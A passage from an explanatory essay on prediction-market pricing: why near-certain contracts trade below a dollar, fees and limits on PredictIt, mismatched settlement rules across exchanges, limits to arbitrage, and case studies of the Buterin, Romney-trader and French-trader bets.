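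The paper also estimates the return traders demand for waiting. It uses Polymarket contracts in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for a week and didn't later collapse. For each length of wait, it takes the highest prices, which should belong to the contracts that traders doubted least. These prices implied returns of between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how high the cutoff was set. Near-certain shares were underpriced by about 1.7 cents more for every extra 100 days of waiting, and adjusting for the demanded return removed between 48% and 88% of that increase. The 88% figure is less reliable because the 6.9% return behind it probably includes some real doubt about the outcomes.

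Exchanges can reduce the interest traders give up while their money is tied up. Kalshi pays interest on traders' money, and prices of near-certain contracts stay closer to a dollar there than on Polymarket, although the two exchanges differ in many other ways. Polymarket pays 4% a year on some long-running contracts, which would raise the return on the 97-cent share to about 7%. A trader can also collect that 4% without risk by holding both YES and NO, so she may demand a higher return from contracts that don't qualify. Exchanges can also return the money early, as Polymarket's converter does for NO shares. Gebele and colleagues have built a prototype that would do the same for YES shares.

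Some people will even pay to avoid waiting an hour. Holders of winning shares on Polymarket sometimes sell them for 99.9 cents after an event instead of waiting for the official settlement, when each share pays $1. The most successful buyer made almost 35,000 of these trades, typically waited about an hour for settlement, and earned $23,616 in total.

The wait for a payout explains gaps of a few cents, or more on very long contracts, but not a price of 85 cents for a share that is sure to pay $1 in two months.

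### PredictIt's fees and limits

PredictIt, an American political market run by a New Zealand university, took 10% of the profit on each winning contract and 5% of every withdrawal. It also limited each trader to $850 per contract and each contract to 5,000 traders. *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets* (Stershic and Gujral, 2020) compared it with the Iowa market, which has no such fees.

On April 6, 2016, PredictIt's bids for eight possible winners of the presidential election added up to $1.21. Someone who sold one share of each would collect $1.21, pay out at most $1, and keep at least 21 cents before fees. But PredictIt charged its 10% fee on the profitable sales without deducting the loss on the other one. If Joe Biden, whose bid was 2 cents, had won, the other seven sales would have made $1.19 and the fee would have been 11.9 cents, more than half the profit, leaving 9.1 cents.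 Selling slightly more shares of the favourites raised the guaranteed profit to 13 cents for each Biden share sold. With the $850 limit, the total profit was about $113.

Once the bids fall far enough, nobody gains by pushing them down further. If the lowest bid is 1 cent, selling one share of each candidate pays only when the bids add up to more than $1.11. Stershic and Gujral's figures for three presidential markets show the effect:

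| Market | Days studied | Bids total more than $1.10 | Profit after fees above 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredictIt, 2016 election | 782 | 640 | 407 |
| PredictIt, 2020 election | 462 | 289 | 0 |
| Iowa, 2016 election | 707 | 4 | 4 |

The bids had to be estimated from closing prices, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the contrast with Iowa is very large. In the 2020 market, prices were too high on most days, but traders could have made little money from it.

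A rule change in October 2015 helps explain why profits were larger in the earlier market. Before then, PredictIt held money against each contract separately. Under that rule, selling all eight candidates at the April 2016 prices would have tied up $6.79 until the election for a profit of 9.1 cents. Under the new rule, PredictIt held only the most a trader could lose on all the linked contracts together, which is nothing for an arbitrageur. Stershic and Gujral estimate that available profits fell by 55 cents a share after the change, after adjusting for trading volume and the number of candidates. Their estimate compares the periods before and after the rule change, so other changes could account for part of the fall.

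PredictIt also banned automated trading, so nobody could run a program like the one that kept Iowa's prices consistent. *Understanding market functionality and trading success* (Schmitz and Rothschild, 2019) concludes that the fees, the ban and a limit of one account per person left little profit to cover the fixed costs of trading.

The fees protected wrong prices on single contracts too. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* recalls that PredictIt gave Donald Trump a 9% chance of being the next president long after he had lost in 2020, and gave Kamala Harris 7% after she lost in 2024. Suppose someone was certain in 2020 that Trump was finished, and deposited money to buy NO at 91 cents. She would win 9 cents, pay 0.9 cents of it in fees, and lose 5% of the remaining 99.1 cents when she withdrew it. She would end up with 94.1 cents, a gain of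 about 3 cents a share, or $29 on the full $850. If NO had cost more than about 94.5 cents, she would have lost money by betting on a certainty. (A trader with money already on the site had more reason to buy, because she would have to pay the withdrawal fee on that money anyway.)

### Contracts that look alike

Different exchanges often have different prices for what seems to be the same event. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes used a language model to look for matches among 102,275 events on ten exchanges, and about 6% had a closely related event on another exchange. Even among the most heavily traded matches, prices typically stayed 2–4% away from the point where arbitrage would stop being profitable.

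Some gaps last because the contracts are different. Kalshi settles its contract on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket uses readings from LaGuardia Airport. Suppose a trader buys YES on one and NO on the other for a total of 95 cents. She makes 5 cents if both readings fall on the same side of the threshold. If they don't, she receives either $2 or nothing, so she needs to know something about the weather at both places.

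*Investors are betting big on ‘prediction markets’ Kalshi and Polymarket* (Roberts, 2025) gives another example. Both exchanges had a contract on whether Trump would leave office, but Kalshi's rules paid YES holders only in part if he died, and Polymarket's had no such provision. Someone who bought YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket would have received only that partial payment if he had died. Settlement can also surprise people who have read the rules. Polymarket paid NO holders in a contract on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit to the White House, although news outlets had described his clothes as a suit.

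The 2024 presidential election had the same problem on a much larger scale. Polymarket settled its contract on Trump when the major networks called the race, and Kalshi waited for the inauguration. The four possible combinations are:

| | YES on Polymarket, NO on Kalshi | NO on Polymarket, YES on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Networks call it for Trump, and he takes office | $1 | $1 |
| Networks call it for Trump, but he doesn't take office | $2 | $0 |
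| Networks call it for his opponent, and Trump doesn't take office | $1 | $1 |
| Networks call it for his opponent, but Trump takes office | $0 | $2 |

Before election night, the two prices differed by about 3 cents on average after trading costs, and by as much as 7 cents for sustained periods. A trader who bought a pair (YES on one market and NO on the other) for 97 cents on October 21 would have earned about 110% a year if she was paid on election night, but 13% if she had to wait for the inauguration. If she held YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi, how long she waited depended on who won.

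Gebele and Matthes also simulated a trader who, from 2022, always bought the matched pair with the highest annual return and held it to settlement. She made 15 trades in 800 days and multiplied her money by about 13, a gain of roughly 19% a trade. I would treat that result cautiously because the largest gaps are the most likely to involve a difference in the rules that the matching missed, as it did with the two weather stations. The return also doesn't show how much money the trader could have invested before the gaps closed.

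### When a gap widens first

Suppose two exchanges list the same contract under identical rules, and an arbitrageur buys YES on one at 60 cents and NO on the other at 35. She is sure to make 5 cents if she holds both to settlement. A week later, YES has fallen to 55 cents on the first exchange and NO to 30 on the second. Her pair would now sell for 85 cents, 10 cents less than she paid, though it is still certain to pay a dollar.

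If the money is her own, she can wait. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny point out that professional arbitrageurs mostly invest other people's money, and that their clients judge them by recent results. Say she runs a fund that bought a million pairs for $950,000. The pairs' market value falls to $850,000, and the clients ask for half their money back. She sells 500,000 pairs at a loss of $50,000, and the rest make a profit of $25,000 at settlement. The fund has lost $25,000 on a trade that couldn't have lost money if held to settlement, and her selling has pushed the prices further apart. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that arbitrage can be weakest when prices are furthest from their proper values. A manager who foresees this will also invest less at the start.

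### Vitalik Buterin and the 2020 election

In September 2020, prices on Augur, a prediction market that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, implied that Trump had nearly a 50% chance of re-election. Vitalik Buterin, who helped create Ethereum, was no expert on American politics, but people he respected thought that was far too high. He recounts in an essay on HackerNoon that he bought $2,000 of shares that would pay if Trump lost.

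After Joe Biden won, the shares should have risen to nearly a dollar, but they stayed around 85 cents for more than a month while Trump's legal challenges failed. On December 11, the Supreme Court rejected his attempt to overturn the result, and the price rose to 88 cents. Buterin had started buying heavily in November and ended up with more than 367,000 shares, which cost him $308,249, or about 84 cents each. He made $56,803 after fees.

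The trader betting against Trump moved the price only briefly. He could spend between $5,000 and $10,000 at a time before the price got too bad, and he could buy more later. Trump's supporters needed only about $60,000 to take the other side of his whole position, because they paid around 16 cents a share. When a price is near a dollar or near zero, the people correcting it need several times as much money as the people who are wrong.

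Buterin had four explanations for why so few others bought. The first was that traders feared Augur's software would fail or its users, who vote on results, would report a false one. He came to think this mattered little. Augur also sold shares that paid if it declared the contract invalid, and these cost less than 2 cents, even though an attacker could have made far more from them than from Trump shares. That low price is good evidence that traders weren't worried about an invalid result. It is weaker evidence that they weren't worried about a false report of a Trump win, because such a report would have paid holders of Trump shares, which were trading at 15 cents.

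Buterin's second explanation, which he came to take more seriously, was the cost of tying up money. A gain of 18% in two months is about 175% a year. But he didn't want to sell his ether, Ethereum's currency, so he borrowed against it, putting up more than $3 of ether for every dollar he borrowed. Including that collateral, he had committed around $1 million. Allowing for a 3% chance of Augur failing, he puts the return on that amount at about 35% a year. That seems too low for his own case, since he wanted to keep the ether anyway and would still have gained if its price had risen. The loan did add a risk unrelated to the election, because he could have been forced to sell his collateral if the price of ether had fallen by about half.

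The third was that the trade was technically difficult. Buterin couldn't get Augur's own site to accept his orders and had to use another. The fourth was that clever people are too modest, and assume there must be something wrong with an opportunity nobody else has taken. He concludes that people should trust their own reasoning more often.

Ordinary caution explains much of the gap, though modesty may also have played a part. Someone who wants a 5% return for two months of risk and trouble should pay 85 cents for a contract that pays $1 only if she is at least 89% sure of being paid. An 11% chance of a problem with the courts, the software or her own understanding of it is enough to keep her out. That much doubt was reasonable in early November, but much harder to defend after the Supreme Court's decision.

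### The Romney trader in 2012

In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi identify one Intrade account that placed about a quarter of all the money bet on Mitt Romney over the campaign, and a third in the last two weeks. Its owner kept buying Romney contracts and selling Barack Obama contracts, and had $6.9 million at risk by the end.

For months, Obama's price was 5 to 10 points higher on the British exchange Betfair than on Intrade. Suppose a contract paying a dollar if Obama won cost 70 cents on Intrade and 78 on Betfair. A trader could buy Obama on Intrade for 70 cents and Romney on Betfair for 22, spending 92 cents to receive a dollar whichever of them won. Betfair took between 2% and 5% of winnings, which would have left a profit of at least 4 cents. But an arbitrageur needed money on both exchanges, had to deal in pounds on Betfair, and couldn't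 use a position on one exchange as security for the other. Betfair was also harder for Americans to use.

The trader's effect was clearest on election day. That afternoon, Intrade had bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30% of their payout, and offers to sell a similar number of Obama contracts at 70 to 71%. Obama's price on Betfair moved with the news, but on Intrade it hardly moved for hours. At 7:30 p.m., clearing the offers would have taken more than $100,000, and people who wanted to buy Obama contracts could not send new money to Intrade in time. The trader spent over $375,000 in the next 90 minutes. He stopped around 9, and Obama's price quickly rose to Betfair's level. An hour later he returned with much lower bids for Romney. Obama won, and the trader lost all $6.9 million.

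Most people who sold Romney or bought Obama on Intrade were trading with the man who was betting heavily on Romney. The most successful trader risked $2.1 million, mostly on Obama, and made $867,059. A program that sold every candidate whenever their prices added up to more than the winner would pay out made $61,871, and never had more than $9,877 at risk.

Outsiders don't know the trader's motive. He may have believed Romney would win, although he could have made the same bet more cheaply on Betfair. He may have been hedging, but probably not against the stock market as a whole. When Obama's price fell from 71 to about 65 cents around the first debate, stock futures fell slightly, whereas they would have risen if the pattern from the 2004 election had held. Rothschild and Sethi find it more plausible that he wanted to make Romney look competitive, to help with donations, morale and turnout.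 For a wealthy supporter, $6.9 million might have seemed a modest price in an election on which the campaigns and their allies spent $2.6 billion. His orders fit that explanation well, but they would also fit a stubborn believer in Romney who had set a maximum price.

### The French trader in 2024

In the autumn of 2024, a French trader bet more than $30 million on Trump through several Polymarket accounts. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he only wanted to make money. He thought polls were missing some of Trump's supporters, so he paid for surveys that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. People who won't admit to supporting a candidate may still answer honestly about their neighbours. He kept the results private, so other traders could see his bets but not check his evidence.

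Trump's price on Polymarket rose from around 50 cents at the start of October to above 60 later in the month, while most polls showed a close race. It is hard to say how much of the rise the large Trump buyer caused. Polymarket's trading on the election eventually came to $3.3 billion, so he was a much smaller part of his market than the Romney trader had been. Kalshi's price also stayed within a few cents of Polymarket's, either because arbitrageurs spread the effect of his buying to Kalshi or because traders there had reached a similar view without him. When Polymarket's price was higher, an arbitrageur had to buy NO there and YES on Kalshi, and both contracts would have paid nothing if Trump had won the election but never taken office.

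The people on the other side of the French trader's bets were mostly buying Harris shares at around 40 cents or selling Trump shares they already owned. He held his position until the result and made tens of millions of dollars when Trump won.

Before the votes were counted, the French trader's case looked much like the Romney trader's. Both had bet a fortune on the Republican at a price many observers thought too high, and both faced suspicions of manipulation. The important difference is that the French trader gave a reason for his bet that others could in principle test.

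### How a disagreement ends

Suppose a trader with $1,000 and p = 0.60 makes the full Kelly bet at 40 cents. She buys 833 YES shares for $333. Her disagreement with the market could end in several ways:

| What happens | She sells or settles at | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The price rises to her estimate | $0.60 | +$167 |
| She lowers her estimate to the price | $0.40 | $0 |
| The price falls and she needs the money | $0.30 | −$83 |
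| She waits and the event happens | $1.00 | +$500 |
| She waits and it doesn't happen | $0 | −$333 |

The gap may also last a long time, even without fees or limits. Once she owns 833 shares, she has all the risk she wants. If the sellers also hold as much as they want, neither side has a reason to trade, and the price can stay at 40 cents while she still believes the probability is 60%.

Selling at 60 cents is the most comfortable outcome for her, but it shows only that other traders came to agree with her or that someone with a lot of money wanted to buy. In the third case, she sells because of her finances but still thinks the shares are worth 60 cents, so an outsider could easily mistake the sale for a change of mind.

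On Intrade in 2012, 87% of the traders in the two main contracts never switched sides, and 64% bet on only one side and held their typical contract until settlement. Buterin and the French trader also waited for settlement. The Romney trader kept nearly all his contracts too, but the gap between Intrade and Betfair closed when he stopped bidding, before the election was settled.

### One result is weak evidence

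It is tempting to conclude that Buterin and the French trader had better probabilities than the market and that the Romney trader had a worse one. As with Nora and Owen, what counts is how much probability each side gave to what happened. None of the three published a precise estimate to go with his trades, so the traders' figures here are guesses, and the market's are rounded:

| Trader | Trader's probability for what happened | Market's probability | Ratio in favour of the more accurate side |
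|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin, after the vote | 98% | 85% | 1.15 to the trader |
| Romney trader | 50% | 70% | 1.4 to the market |
| French trader | 90% | 60% | 1.5 to the trader |

If someone at first thought the French trader and the market were equally likely to have the better estimate, Trump's victory should raise their probability for the trader to 60%. The same calculation for Buterin gives only 54%. The profits were large because the stakes were large, and their size doesn't affect these percentages.

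Each of these traders is famous for a single bet, and a longer record would be much more informative. If a trader correctly estimates a 90% probability each time and the market price implies 60%, the ratio reaches 20 to 1 after about 13 independent bets on average.

Which forecast looks more accurate also depends on the question. Buterin notes that before the 2020 election Nate Silver gave Biden about a 90% chance and market prices implied about 60%, so Biden's victory favoured Silver by 1.5 to 1. But Silver's middle forecast was around 370 electoral votes for Biden, while Buterin guesses that a 60% chance would correspond to about 300. Biden got 306, so the markets may have been closer on the margin of victory.

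Evidence from before the result can be more useful than the result itself. By mid-December 2020, anyone could read the court decisions and see that 88 cents was too low, even if Augur had later failed and Buterin had lost everything. Pollsters can also test the French trader's method by asking people how their neighbours will vote in hundreds of smaller elections and comparing the answers with the votes.
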